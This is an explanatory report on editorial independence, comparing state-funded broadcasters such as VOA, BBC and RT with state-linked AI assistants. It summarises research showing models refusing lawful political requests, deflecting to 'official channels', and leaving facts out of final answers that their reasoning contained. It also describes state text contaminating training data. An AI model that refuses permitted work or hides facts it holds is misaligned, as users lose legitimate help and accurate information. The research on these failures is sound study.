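# Editorial independence for state-linked AI assistants: lessons from state-funded broadcasters

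## State-funded broadcasters and state-linked AI assistants

A state-linked assistant is an AI assistant that a government owns, funds, commissions, customises or can legally instruct on content. Suppose a citizen asks one whether the government mishandled its flood-relief contracts. Auditors have criticised the ministry, the minister denies wrongdoing and the opposition wants a resignation. The assistant might set out the auditors' findings, repeat the minister's denial or decline to answer. The government behind it has an interest in which response the citizen gets.

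State-funded international broadcasters have faced the same conflict for about a century, because they report on the governments that fund them. Legislators and broadcasters have developed protections for editorial independence, meaning the power to decide what to say, and how, without instruction or reprisal from an owner, funder or government. The long record of which protections held and which failed can help anyone designing an AI assistant.

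### Four kinds of state link

Ownership is the plainest link: the government holds the company or institute that builds or runs the assistant. Proposals for a public AI corporation belong here. Ownership does not settle who picks the boss, though. The French state owns all of France Médias Monde, the parent of the television channel France 24 and the radio service RFI, yet State Media Monitor's *France Médias Monde (FMM)* records that the broadcasting regulator, Arcom, appoints the chief executive and that state representatives hold only five of the fifteen board seats. (State Media Monitor is a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center that classifies state and public media worldwide.)

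A state can fund an organization without owning it. Germany's international broadcaster, Deutsche Welle, has its own supervisory councils but depends on the federal budget, which allots it €414.9 million for 2026, €10.1 million less than the year before, according to State Media Monitor's *ARD*. Many national language models, which states back to serve their countries' languages, institutions or strategic independence, would be in the same position if they relied on public grants or public computing time. The funder doesn't issue orders in this arrangement, but it can still cut the next budget.

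A government may also be a customer, buying a commercial model and having the supplier adapt it with its own instructions and documents. Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, is a close parallel. It is funded mainly by viewer fees but carries out international broadcasting at a minister's request. Under the Broadcasting Act, the minister may specify the areas, the content and "other necessary matters", according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Request for the Implementation of International Broadcasting in FY 2026* (2026). The ministry sent the request on 7 April 2026, and NHK accepted it the same day.

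A state can regulate assistants that it neither owns nor funds. It can set rules for what any assistant on its market may say, including one that a private company built abroad. Such rules can enforce a government's line or guard against one. In March 2022 the British regulator Ofcom revoked the licence of the Russian network RT. State Media Monitor's *RT* (2022) lists Ofcom's grounds, including RT's ties to the Russian state and 29 pending investigations into due impartiality, the British standard of fairness between views, adjusted to the subject and the evidence. Every assistant is subject to some law, such as defamation law, so this fourth link must mean only a power to direct what the assistant tells people about public affairs. An assistant can have several of these links to a state at once.

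### The main international broadcasters

Formal guarantees of independence take a few forms. The BBC has a charter, a founding document that sets out its purpose, powers and duties and guarantees its independence. For the World Service, the BBC also agrees objectives, priorities, targets and languages with the Foreign Secretary, under a clause that expressly preserves its editorial independence, according to State Media Monitor's *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)*.

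American broadcasters rely on a firewall, a legal or organisational rule that bars officials from interfering in content decisions. Voice of America (VOA) is part of a federal agency, the U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM). State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) quotes the statute that establishes VOA's firewall. USAGM says that editors, reporters and other journalists make the final decisions on what to cover and how. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty is a private nonprofit corporation that receives its federal grants through USAGM, and it also cites US law as the protection for its journalism.

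State Media Monitor's *China Media Group* finds no editorial independence in the parent of the international channel CGTN. State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)* finds no Qatari statute that would secure Al Jazeera's editorial independence, but for NHK, its *Japan Broadcasting Corporation (NHK)* (2026) points to two articles of the Broadcasting Act.

| Broadcaster | Owner or legal form | Main funder | Formal guarantee of independence |
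|---|---|---|---|
| BBC World Service | BBC, a chartered corporation without shareholders | Licence fee, plus a Foreign Office grant (£137 million in 2025/26) | Royal Charter, article 3; Framework Agreement, clause 33 |
| Voice of America | US federal government, through USAGM | US Congress | Firewall statute, 22 U.S.C. 6204(b) |
| Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty | Private nonprofit corporation | US Congress, through USAGM grants | The same statute, which also covers grantees |
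| Deutsche Welle | Public institution under federal law | German federal budget | Basic Law, article 5, on broadcasting freedom |
| France Médias Monde | French state | Earmarked share of VAT, plus foreign ministry money | Law No. 86-1067, article 43-11 |
| NHK World | NHK, a statutory public corporation | Reception fees, plus state money for requested broadcasts | Broadcasting Act, articles 3 and 32 |
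| Al Jazeera | Private corporation for public benefit; filings point to the Emir of Qatar as owner | Qatari state, by outside estimates above 90% | None in statute; internal codes only |
| RT | TV-Novosti, a non-commercial body that a state news agency founded | Russian federal budget, about 90% of 2024 spending | Law on Mass Media, articles 3, 18 and 19 |
| CGTN | China Media Group, under the Communist Party's Central Publicity Department | Chinese state | None |

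The last column does not reliably show what happens in the newsroom. Russian law prohibits censorship and describes editorial offices as professionally independent, but State Media Monitor found no independent supervisory board, protected appointment procedure or outside oversight at RT that could enforce these provisions. The US Treasury said in 2024 that some senior RT staff reported to or briefed Russian officials.

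Al Jazeera denies that Qatar owns or controls it, and its English channel has won praise for investigations and conflict reporting that irritated governments across the Middle East. But State Media Monitor finds that Qatari domestic affairs and the ruling family remain effectively off limits. A state-linked AI assistant could likewise be frank about every government except its own, and a general test of its political answers would miss the problem.

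### State-funded and state-controlled

Defenders of public broadcasters often argue that a broadcaster can take public money without taking orders from the government. British Broadcasting Challenge's *Rebuilding the BBC for Britain and the World*, a 2023 manifesto by media academics, writers and producers, calls the BBC "a national – not a state – broadcaster". It also acknowledges that ministers influence the BBC by appointing its chair, setting the terms of Charter renewal and fixing the level of funding. Distinguishing national from state broadcasters therefore requires examining each of these powers separately.

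State Media Monitor's *A Typology* classifies media outlets by three criteria, which are funding, governance and editorial control. An outlet counts as predominantly state-funded when direct state support makes up at least half of its annual budget. The state controls governance when it holds majority ownership or appoints most of the board on political grounds. It controls the editorial line when journalists cannot make editorial decisions independently, whether the pressure comes through the budget and the board or from outside officials and allied companies. These criteria yield seven models, and State Media Monitor's *The World's State and Public Media Database* gives the number of outlets in each for 2026.

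| Model | State funding | State governance | State editorial control | Entries, 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-Controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes | 367 | VOA, RT, Al Jazeera, China Media Group |
| Captured Public | Partly or indirectly | Yes | Yes | 79 | Xinhua, the Chinese news agency |
| Captured Private | Partly or indirectly | No | Yes | 47 | 13 outlets in Serbia and Turkey |
| Independent State-Funded and State-Managed | Yes | Yes | No | 50 | France Médias Monde |
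| Independent State-Funded | Yes | No | No | 15 | Deutsche Welle |
| Independent State-Managed | No | Yes | No | 12 | NHK |
| Independent Public | No | No | No | 18 | BBC |

In this scheme, an outlet is "state-funded" if the state supplies most of its money and "state-controlled" if the state controls its coverage. Of the 588 outlets, 432 are state-funded, and the state controls the coverage of 367 of those, or 85 per cent. Across the whole database, the share that is controlled or captured is almost the same, at 83.8 per cent. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of funding, because private outlets enter the database only once the state has captured them, but it gives little support to the idea that an assistant would be safe from state control if its funding came from elsewhere.

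The editorial test matters most, and State Media Monitor calls it the hardest of the three to assess. Country researchers judge it from an outlet's record, so a classification can change even if the law does not. State Media Monitor classified VOA as independent from 2022 to 2024 and has classified it as State-Controlled since 2025, although the firewall statute was in force throughout. It bases the current rating on reported intervention in VOA's editorial decisions as well as on cuts. The rating does not cover Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which would need its own assessment.

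The controlled share fell slightly in 2026, from 84.6 per cent. *Independent by Exception* (Dragomir, 2026) attributes the fall to changes in which outlets the database includes. Among the 574 outlets present in both years, 92 were independent in each year. Europe has 59 of the 95 independent outlets, and only 47 of the 168 jurisdictions have one. A government outside Europe that wants an independent assistant would usually have no working example among its own media to copy.

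### How an assistant produces a political answer

The citizen's question about the flood-relief contracts meets the results of five separate processes, and a state can act on any of them.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from very large amounts of text. Training software has the model predict the next fragment of a passage, measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. If the text repeats the minister's account ten times for each mention of the audit, the model becomes more likely to produce the minister's account than to mention the audit. The closest equivalent in a newsroom is the archive of old coverage that a reporter reads before writing.

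News organizations' archives are sometimes used to train AI models. NHK is developing its own language model technology from roughly forty years of broadcast data, some twenty million sentences, and State Media Monitor notes that *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, supplies a curated corpus to model developers. State-aligned text can also enter training data without developers seeking it out. In April 2026 DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, reported finding material from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. This finding does not establish how much the material changes models' answers. Removing a discredited report from a finished model is harder than withdrawing it from an archive, and developers have no simple way to do it, because training spreads the influence of each text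 across the model's internal numbers.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses. Developers supply sample answers, score the model's attempts and adjust it to produce higher-scoring answers. Some publish a behaviour specification, a document that states how the model should answer. Post-training resembles staff training at a broadcaster, where a new reporter learns the house style and which allegations need a second source. The resulting habits extend beyond the training examples, so a developer who rewards caution about corruption claims may unintentionally get caution about the flood-relief audit as well.

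The system prompt corresponds to an editor's instruction. It contains standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's question, and users usually cannot see it. The operator could add a sentence telling the model to describe the contracts in the ministry's words.

A model may have learned nothing about a recent scandal in training. Many assistants therefore search the web and add passages from the results to the model's input, alongside the question. These passages serve the same purpose as a journalist's sources. If the operator restricts the search to government sites, the answer will be based on press releases, even if the model is otherwise balanced.

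The last control is the output filter, separate software that blocks or replaces a question or an answer. Its counterpart in broadcasting is the censor who reads copy before it airs. A filter may check the text against a list of terms, such as a minister's name, or use a second model to judge it. If the filter intervenes, the citizen sees a stock message instead of an answer.

A government's link to an assistant affects which of these stages it can influence. An owner that develops its own model can influence all five. A government that buys a finished model will mostly work through the system prompt, the document collection and the filter, and it inherits the supplier's earlier choices. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which stage shaped a reply. A bland reply about the contracts might result from a lack of training text on the subject, a cautious scoring rule or a direct order.

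### Where the newsroom comparison fails

A broadcast reaches everyone in the same form, and anyone can record it. Ofcom could investigate RT because it could replay the programmes. An assistant answers each user separately, and its answers vary with the wording of the question, the language, the earlier conversation and any stored details about the user. Most assistants also choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer a minute later. The operator may keep logs, but the public has no shared record to examine. A screenshot shows that an assistant gave an answer once, but not how often it gives that answer.

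An improper instruction also involves more people at a broadcaster than at an AI developer. In a newsroom it has to pass through editors, producers and presenters, any of whom can refuse, leak or sue. NPR reported in January 2026 that a USAGM executive had urged staff of VOA's Persian service not to book guests who might criticise President Trump. It cited a text message in which one of the service's journalists told a commentator that management could allow no critique of the president. Two months later, four VOA journalists, Reporters Without Borders and PEN America sued. According to State Media Monitor's summary of the complaint, they accuse management of suppressing stories and making VOA run White House talking points almost verbatim. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. The public knows of the dispute because journalists inside VOA objected. By contrast, a changed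 line in an AI assistant's system prompt takes effect in every new conversation at once, and perhaps two or three engineers know about it.

Broadcasters' rules for AI depend on people deciding what gets published. The BBC's guidance generally rules out using generative AI to create news content directly. Deutsche Welle has banned publishing AI output without human review since August 2026, and France Médias Monde requires human validation throughout. An assistant that answers thousands of people a minute cannot follow such rules, because nobody reads its answers before citizens do.

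Some of the differences favour the assistant. A bulletin can leave out a flood-relief scandal without viewers noticing, but a citizen who asks an assistant about it and is refused knows that something is missing. Outsiders can also experiment on an assistant in ways no newsroom would permit. They can ask the same question a thousand times, or run a paired-prompt test, which makes the same request about two parties, leaders or governments and compares the answers. However, the results hold only for the version tested, and the operator can change the assistant's instructions the next morning.

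## How government influence reaches a model's answers

Most of the evidence on how governments influence AI models comes from China, where the Communist Party scripts part of the news and the government sets detailed rules for AI services. The scripted news spreads across the web and into the training text of models worldwide, including American models that Chinese officials have no authority over. Companies that offer AI services in China must follow the rules, and they do so by adjusting how they train their models and by filtering questions and answers.

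### Training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues examined the first of these paths in six studies, reported in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They needed several studies because commercial developers keep their training text secret, and training many large models from scratch on different mixtures of text would cost too much.

In the first study, the researchers measured how much state-coordinated text an open training dataset contains. They gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a dataset derived from Common Crawl, the web archive in which DFRLab found Pravda material. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long sequences of words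 with the state material, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword, while for documents about soccer and the weather it was close to the average. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

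The second study looked for traces of this text in finished commercial models. The researchers chose 20-word phrases typical of the state material, gave a model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. A model that can do so was probably trained on the phrase. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as that for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

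A model may contain such text without it affecting the model's answers. The third study is the only one of the six that changed the training text and measured the effect. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers anyone can download), on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

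The comparison with unscripted news separates the effect of the government's wording from that of Chinese news in general. The size of the effect is less certain. The team cautions in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, that recently added documents are more likely to influence a model. Llama 2 also started with little Chinese text, so the new articles probably influenced it more than they would a large commercial model.

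If state media affects commercial models, those models should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English, because a model draws more on text in the language of the question. In the fourth study, the researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who saw the pairs unlabelled, picked the answer that was more favourable to the Chinese government. They picked the one from the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time, but only about half the time when the question had nothing to do with China. When AI models judged the pairs, the figure ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern using questions that real users had put to ChatGPT and to Chinese question-and-answer sites.

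In the sixth study, the team compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, once in the national language and once in English. The lower a country scored on the World Press Freedom Index, the more the national-language answers tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest media, the language made little difference, or the national-language answers were slightly less favourable.

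This last result is only a correlation. People who write in the national language may view their government more warmly than foreigners who write in English, whether or not the state puts pressure on the press. Waight and colleagues concede that each study taken alone has other possible explanations, and they base their argument on how well all six fit together. Their argument is strong for China, where they could manipulate the training text, but they offer no such experiment for the other 37 countries.

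Companies have since retired most of the models in the commercial audits, which date from 2023 and 2024. The team therefore reran its analyses on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the link with press freedom remained. On the project's companion website, *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state-media phrases. Some of that increase may come from a change of method, because the team told only the new models to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer answers. The new country comparison, *Cross-National Audit*, leaves out every question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent, so the results omit a large part of what a DeepSeek user would see.

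Governments may have had this influence without seeking it. The researchers have no evidence that any government deliberately targeted training text. State text is easier to collect because state outlets often publish without a paywall, while many independent newspapers charge readers or sue AI companies for using their articles. However, the incentive to target training text deliberately is growing. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and that some observers think its purpose was to contaminate training data.

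Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence on a model's answers when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrasing and uses a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. They found signs of the same mechanism in answers about national vaccine schedules, so the institution does not have to be a censor. These conditions would apply to many national language models. In a small language, ministries and public agencies may supply much of the usable text even if the press is free.

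### China's rules and the training they require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 covers services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before release. Providers must also ensure that their training data is lawful, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it.

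*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how teams from the Cyberspace Administration of China have audited models' answers to politically sensitive questions. After a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking sensitive content.

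Technical standards turn the broad language of the Measures into specific requirements. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank in Bratislava, describes them. A provider submits 2,000 test questions. The model must handle at least 90 per cent of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits, and it may wrongly refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The provider must also maintain a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered. The limit on wrongful refusals ought to discourage excessive caution, but CEIAS thinks companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves. If so, a company could pass even though its model refuses harmless questions close to a sensitive subject.

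Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics to see whether models from companies under these rules answer differently. They took the topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

| Model | Developed in | Year tested | Refusal rate, Chinese prompts |
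|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | United States | 2023 | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 and GPT-4 | United States | 2023 | Between 0% and 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0% |

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals. The gap in accuracy was less clear. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so about 8 per cent of the time, within the 6 to 10 per cent range of the non-Chinese models. Some wrong answers disputed the question and others left out the main fact. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A model with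 little information about Liu could also have produced that error by accident.

All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages within any one model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

Seven of these nine models date from 2023, and the other two from early 2025. More recent tests still find a gap and identify its triggers more precisely. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Four current Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1 per cent of the requests about China, 24.0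 per cent about the foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent about the invented country. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but sent the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

Those figures are for requests in English. In Chinese the gap between home and abroad shrank from about 62 points to about 20, partly because the models more often avoided the task without openly refusing, for example by pointing to official channels or hedging heavily. Such replies made up 23 per cent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore judge the Chinese-language versions too leniently.

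Individual companies differ a good deal. In July 2026, Quelle and colleagues asked 19 models to write social media posts making a given claim. They used 50 uncontroversial political claims and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the claim that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

| Model | Wrote the post, uncontroversial claims | Wrote the post, claims critical of China |
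|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2 treated the two sets almost alike, even though its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, operates under the same law as DeepSeek. The prompts were all in English, and GLM might be more restrictive in Chinese. Still, the result shows that Chinese law does not force every model to refuse such claims in every setting.

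Researchers can partly locate the source of the restrictions by comparing a model before and after post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes finetuning the base version of Qwen to match the internal activity of the finished version on harmless prompts. The match carried over to other subjects but failed on prompts about topics sensitive in China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such failure. The result suggests that Qwen acquired the sensitivity in post-training, although it cannot show that anyone intended it.

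Further training can partly undo the restrictions that developers train into a model. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), researchers who trained DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to suppressed questions produced versions that refused less and still reasoned well. DeepSeek's own app also runs the model behind filters on the company's servers.

### Filters on questions and answers

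Post-training changes how likely a model is to refuse but cannot guarantee a refusal, so a company with a strict legal duty to suppress certain content has good reason to add a filter. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters of five Chinese services in March 2025 for their 2026 network security conference paper, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls and ran each question five times in each of English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese.

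Of the 240 resulting questions, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These figures leave out refusals by the model itself, so a low count does not mean that a service is open. When Liu and colleagues later asked the four Chinese models merely to classify political requests, Doubao, despite having the fewest blocks, was the only one that refused in some cases.

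The services blocked questions or answers at three points. Some questions never reached the model, and the user received an error message or a suggestion to change the subject. This blocking was very consistent, and four of the services stopped the same questions in every run. Other blocks came after the service had searched the web but before it began to answer. The last kind came while the model was writing, so a user might see a reply appear and then vanish. Those blocks were erratic. Ablove and colleagues recorded 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but the service blocked its answer in all five runs in only 29 of those cases.

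The blocking is erratic because a model's wording varies randomly, and the filter intervenes only if it detects something forbidden in that version of the answer. DeepSeek's filter regularly blocked the answer to "Who is the leader of China?" because a correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. Qwen once wrote a plain, accurate answer to the same question, but its filter, a separate program, replaced the answer with a content security warning.

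All five services have changed since those tests, but filters are still in use. In July 2026, Quelle and colleagues sent Kimi 200 prompts about claims critical of China, and Kimi's provider blocked 55 of them before the model could respond.

Whoever controls a chatbot's web search can affect its answers without blocking anything. Ablove and colleagues found that Baidu-Chat linked to baidu.com 45 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent of Doubao's search results came from a news platform that its parent company owns. In a memo, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) observes that chatbots' answers are often more balanced than the sources they cite. A reader who follows the links to check an answer may therefore read material that is more slanted than the answer.

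### Spillover to other topics and countries

Chinese rules concern what AI services say about China and its political system, and don't cover how a model describes, for example, press freedom in Estonia. In April 2026 CEIAS tested whether the rules also affect answers about other places by asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, protests and foreign policy. Another AI model, Claude, scored each answer from 0 to 3 according to how far material about China had displaced material about the place in the question.

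In the English test, 551 answers, a little under a tenth, scored 2 or 3, and about two thirds of those had almost nothing to do with the country in question. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi did this in about a third of its answers, DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, and Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 much less often. Whether this happened depended on the topic of the question, not on the country's political system or its relations with China. The models answered questions about food, geography and education normally, except when the questions concerned Taiwan.

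On the ten topics with the worst results, the share of such answers rose from 24 per cent in English to 59 per cent in Mandarin. GLM-5's share rose from 8 to 62 per cent, while Qwen's stayed at about 14 per cent. A country that adapts one of these models and tests it only in English could miss most of the problem.

CEIAS attributes the spillover to China's rules. The official slogans in the answers make that plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The test put each question to each model once per language and used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. The figures describe what an OpenRouter user would have seen that month and may not apply to the same models elsewhere.

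Spillover also occurs in American models, whose developers have no duty to protect foreign rulers. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports a test of ten commercial models, most of them American. The Board's researchers asked the models for material criticising governments and leaders in five countries that punish such criticism and five that do not. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the first group and 14 per cent about the second. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where the foreign laws against such criticism did not apply.

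The Fortune journalist Osmonbekov (2026) reports results for individual models. Asked five times for a protest flyer about each leader, Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request about Xi Jinping and the king of Thailand but fulfilled every request about Donald Trump and King Charles. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the Thai and Cambodian kings, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal law or laws against insulting the monarch. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so a developer can avoid the problem. The Board's study does not establish the cause. Nicolas Suzor, who presented the findings for the Board, names biased training data, interactions between safety measures and poor checking as possible explanations, according to a summary by DCN, an academic network on digital rights.

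### Missing data, market choice or instruction

Pan and Xu found that the developer's country mattered far more than the language of the question. This is evidence against the explanation that models fail on these questions because decades of censorship have removed a great deal of political material from the Chinese web. If missing material were the cause, a model should do much worse in Chinese than in English, wherever its developer is based. There is also direct evidence that models withhold facts they have. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers. According to CEIAS's summary, sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning but were missing or changed in the answer. Liu and colleagues' test with swapped city names supports the same conclusion, since a model that can plan a petition in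 Atlanta has enough information to plan one in Shanghai.

American models describe China's leaders more warmly in Chinese than in English, although no Chinese regulator examines them. Slanted training text is the best available explanation for differences in tone between languages. The large effect of Mandarin in the CEIAS test could also come from training text, or from Chinese companies doing more of their political post-training in Chinese.

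Commercial priorities are harder to rule out. Chinese companies might serve customers with other interests, or have less money to spend on accuracy. If so, their models should also lag on harmless subjects. Pan and Xu checked the 30 least sensitive questions in their set and found a much smaller gap. However, a company that loses its licence also loses its customers, so it may avoid censored subjects both to obey the government and to protect its business.

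General caution about politics does not explain the pattern either. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) paired 32 questions about subjects sensitive in China with questions about Western parallels. One pair matched the Tiananmen killings with the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio. For 29 of the pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese case and answered the Western one.

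Government instruction is the explanation that best fits this selectivity. When Liu and colleagues tested requests that supported the government, the Chinese models refused 23.6 per cent of those that only expressed support and 53.7 per cent of those that asked for help mobilising other people to show it. Customers' tastes or patriotic training text are unlikely to produce that difference. It matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors cared more about posts that could bring people together than about criticism as such.

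The models nevertheless went further than those censors, refusing 41.7 per cent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Three of the four models could tell the two kinds of request apart. When asked to sort them, they correctly labelled the criticism as non-mobilising 95.2 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the refusals, including over-compliance by developers, who risk more by allowing a forbidden answer than by refusing a permitted one. Safety training may also contribute. American models also refused 22.9 per cent of requests about China but none of the otherwise identical requests about other countries.

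No experiment isolates the effect of the law. ChatGLM comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The tested version predates the Interim Measures and refused only 10 per cent of Pan and Xu's questions, but the model's academic origins might explain the low refusal rate equally well. The regulator's account of its 2025 campaign is better evidence that the government instructs companies, because in it the regulator names companies that changed their data and filters. The evidence suggests that the rules cause many of the refusals about China, and that companies decide how far beyond the rules to go.

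### What a rule against official interference could reach

A firewall works only where an official does something it can forbid. The clearest case is a direct order to change the system prompt, the filter's list, the search settings or the scoring of answers in post-training. A firewall could prohibit all such orders, provided that someone outside the government can find out about them.

The firewall is less useful against content rules that a government adopts openly. China's registration test is official interference by design, and it has the force of law. A legislature that protects an assistant with an ordinary statute can pass another that requires approved answers. To guard against such rules, the firewall would have to prevent the government from making political content a condition of a licence, grant or purchase, and it would need a legal status that later statutes cannot easily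 override.

Rules for officials mostly can't prevent companies' own caution, because a developer can guess what the ministry would dislike and train the model to avoid it without any official breaking a rule. A law can give developers less reason to guess, for example by protecting them from penalties for accurate answers. An outside body could also measure wrongful refusals with questions the company did not write, which would fix the weakness CEIAS suspects in the Chinese test.

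A domestic firewall bars a government's own ministers from interfering with a national assistant, but it does not bind foreign governments, so it offers no protection from restrictions the assistant inherits from a foreign open-weight model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, citing earlier research, that DeepSeek-R1's censorship passed to other models trained on its output. Pan and Xu mention similar concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists that runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The national developer can test for inherited restrictions and train some of them away.

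Training text is the hardest route to close. A firewall could stop a ministry from supplying an archive on condition that the developer leaves out the ministry's critics, but not from publishing press releases, which is a normal part of its work. If those releases are most of what has been written about the flood-relief contracts in a small language, the assistant may well repeat the minister's denial, even though no official has ever spoken to its developer.

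## Legal firewalls: the record of Voice of America

Since 1976, the United States has tried by law to keep officials from interfering in the news at Voice of America, a government broadcaster. Congress set standards for its news, told the officials above it to respect its independence, and later required a separate board to approve any removal of its director. Appointees of President Donald Trump tested these protections in 2020 and again from 2025, and judges have ruled on several of them.

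### How Congress built the firewall

The oldest layer of VOA's legal firewall is the VOA Charter, written in 1960 and made law in 1976. It requires news that is "accurate, objective, and comprehensive" and forbids VOA to represent any single segment of American society, according to *Lawsuit highlights potential threats to independence at U.S. international broadcasters*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The committee gives journalists free legal help and has filed briefs supporting VOA's staff. The Charter sets standards for VOA's journalism but provides no means of defending it.

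The International Broadcasting Act of 1994 required broadcasters to meet the "highest professional standards" and added a duty for the officials overseeing them to respect their "professional independence and integrity". Joe Biden, then a senator, called these provisions a firewall, and the name stuck, although the word does not appear in the statute. A bipartisan board, which eventually had nine members, oversaw the broadcasters. Officials interviewed for *U.S. Agency for Global Media* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, called the board a critical part of the firewall because no single partisan could shape the coverage.

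In 2013 the State Department's inspector general called the board dysfunctional and blamed both its legal structure and quarrels among its members. The board had proposed a chief executive whom it would choose and supervise. In December 2016 Congress created the post but let the president fill it, subject to Senate approval, and reduced the board to an advisory role. The chief executive could appoint and dismiss the heads of the networks at will. Congress also gave the chief executive the power to "direct and supervise" all broadcasting, restoring the word "direct", which it had deleted from the law in 1998.

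The duty to respect independence stayed in the statute, and President Barack Obama said when he signed the law that it kept the firewall. But in 2019 the inspector general warned that the law had removed an institutional check on the chief executive.

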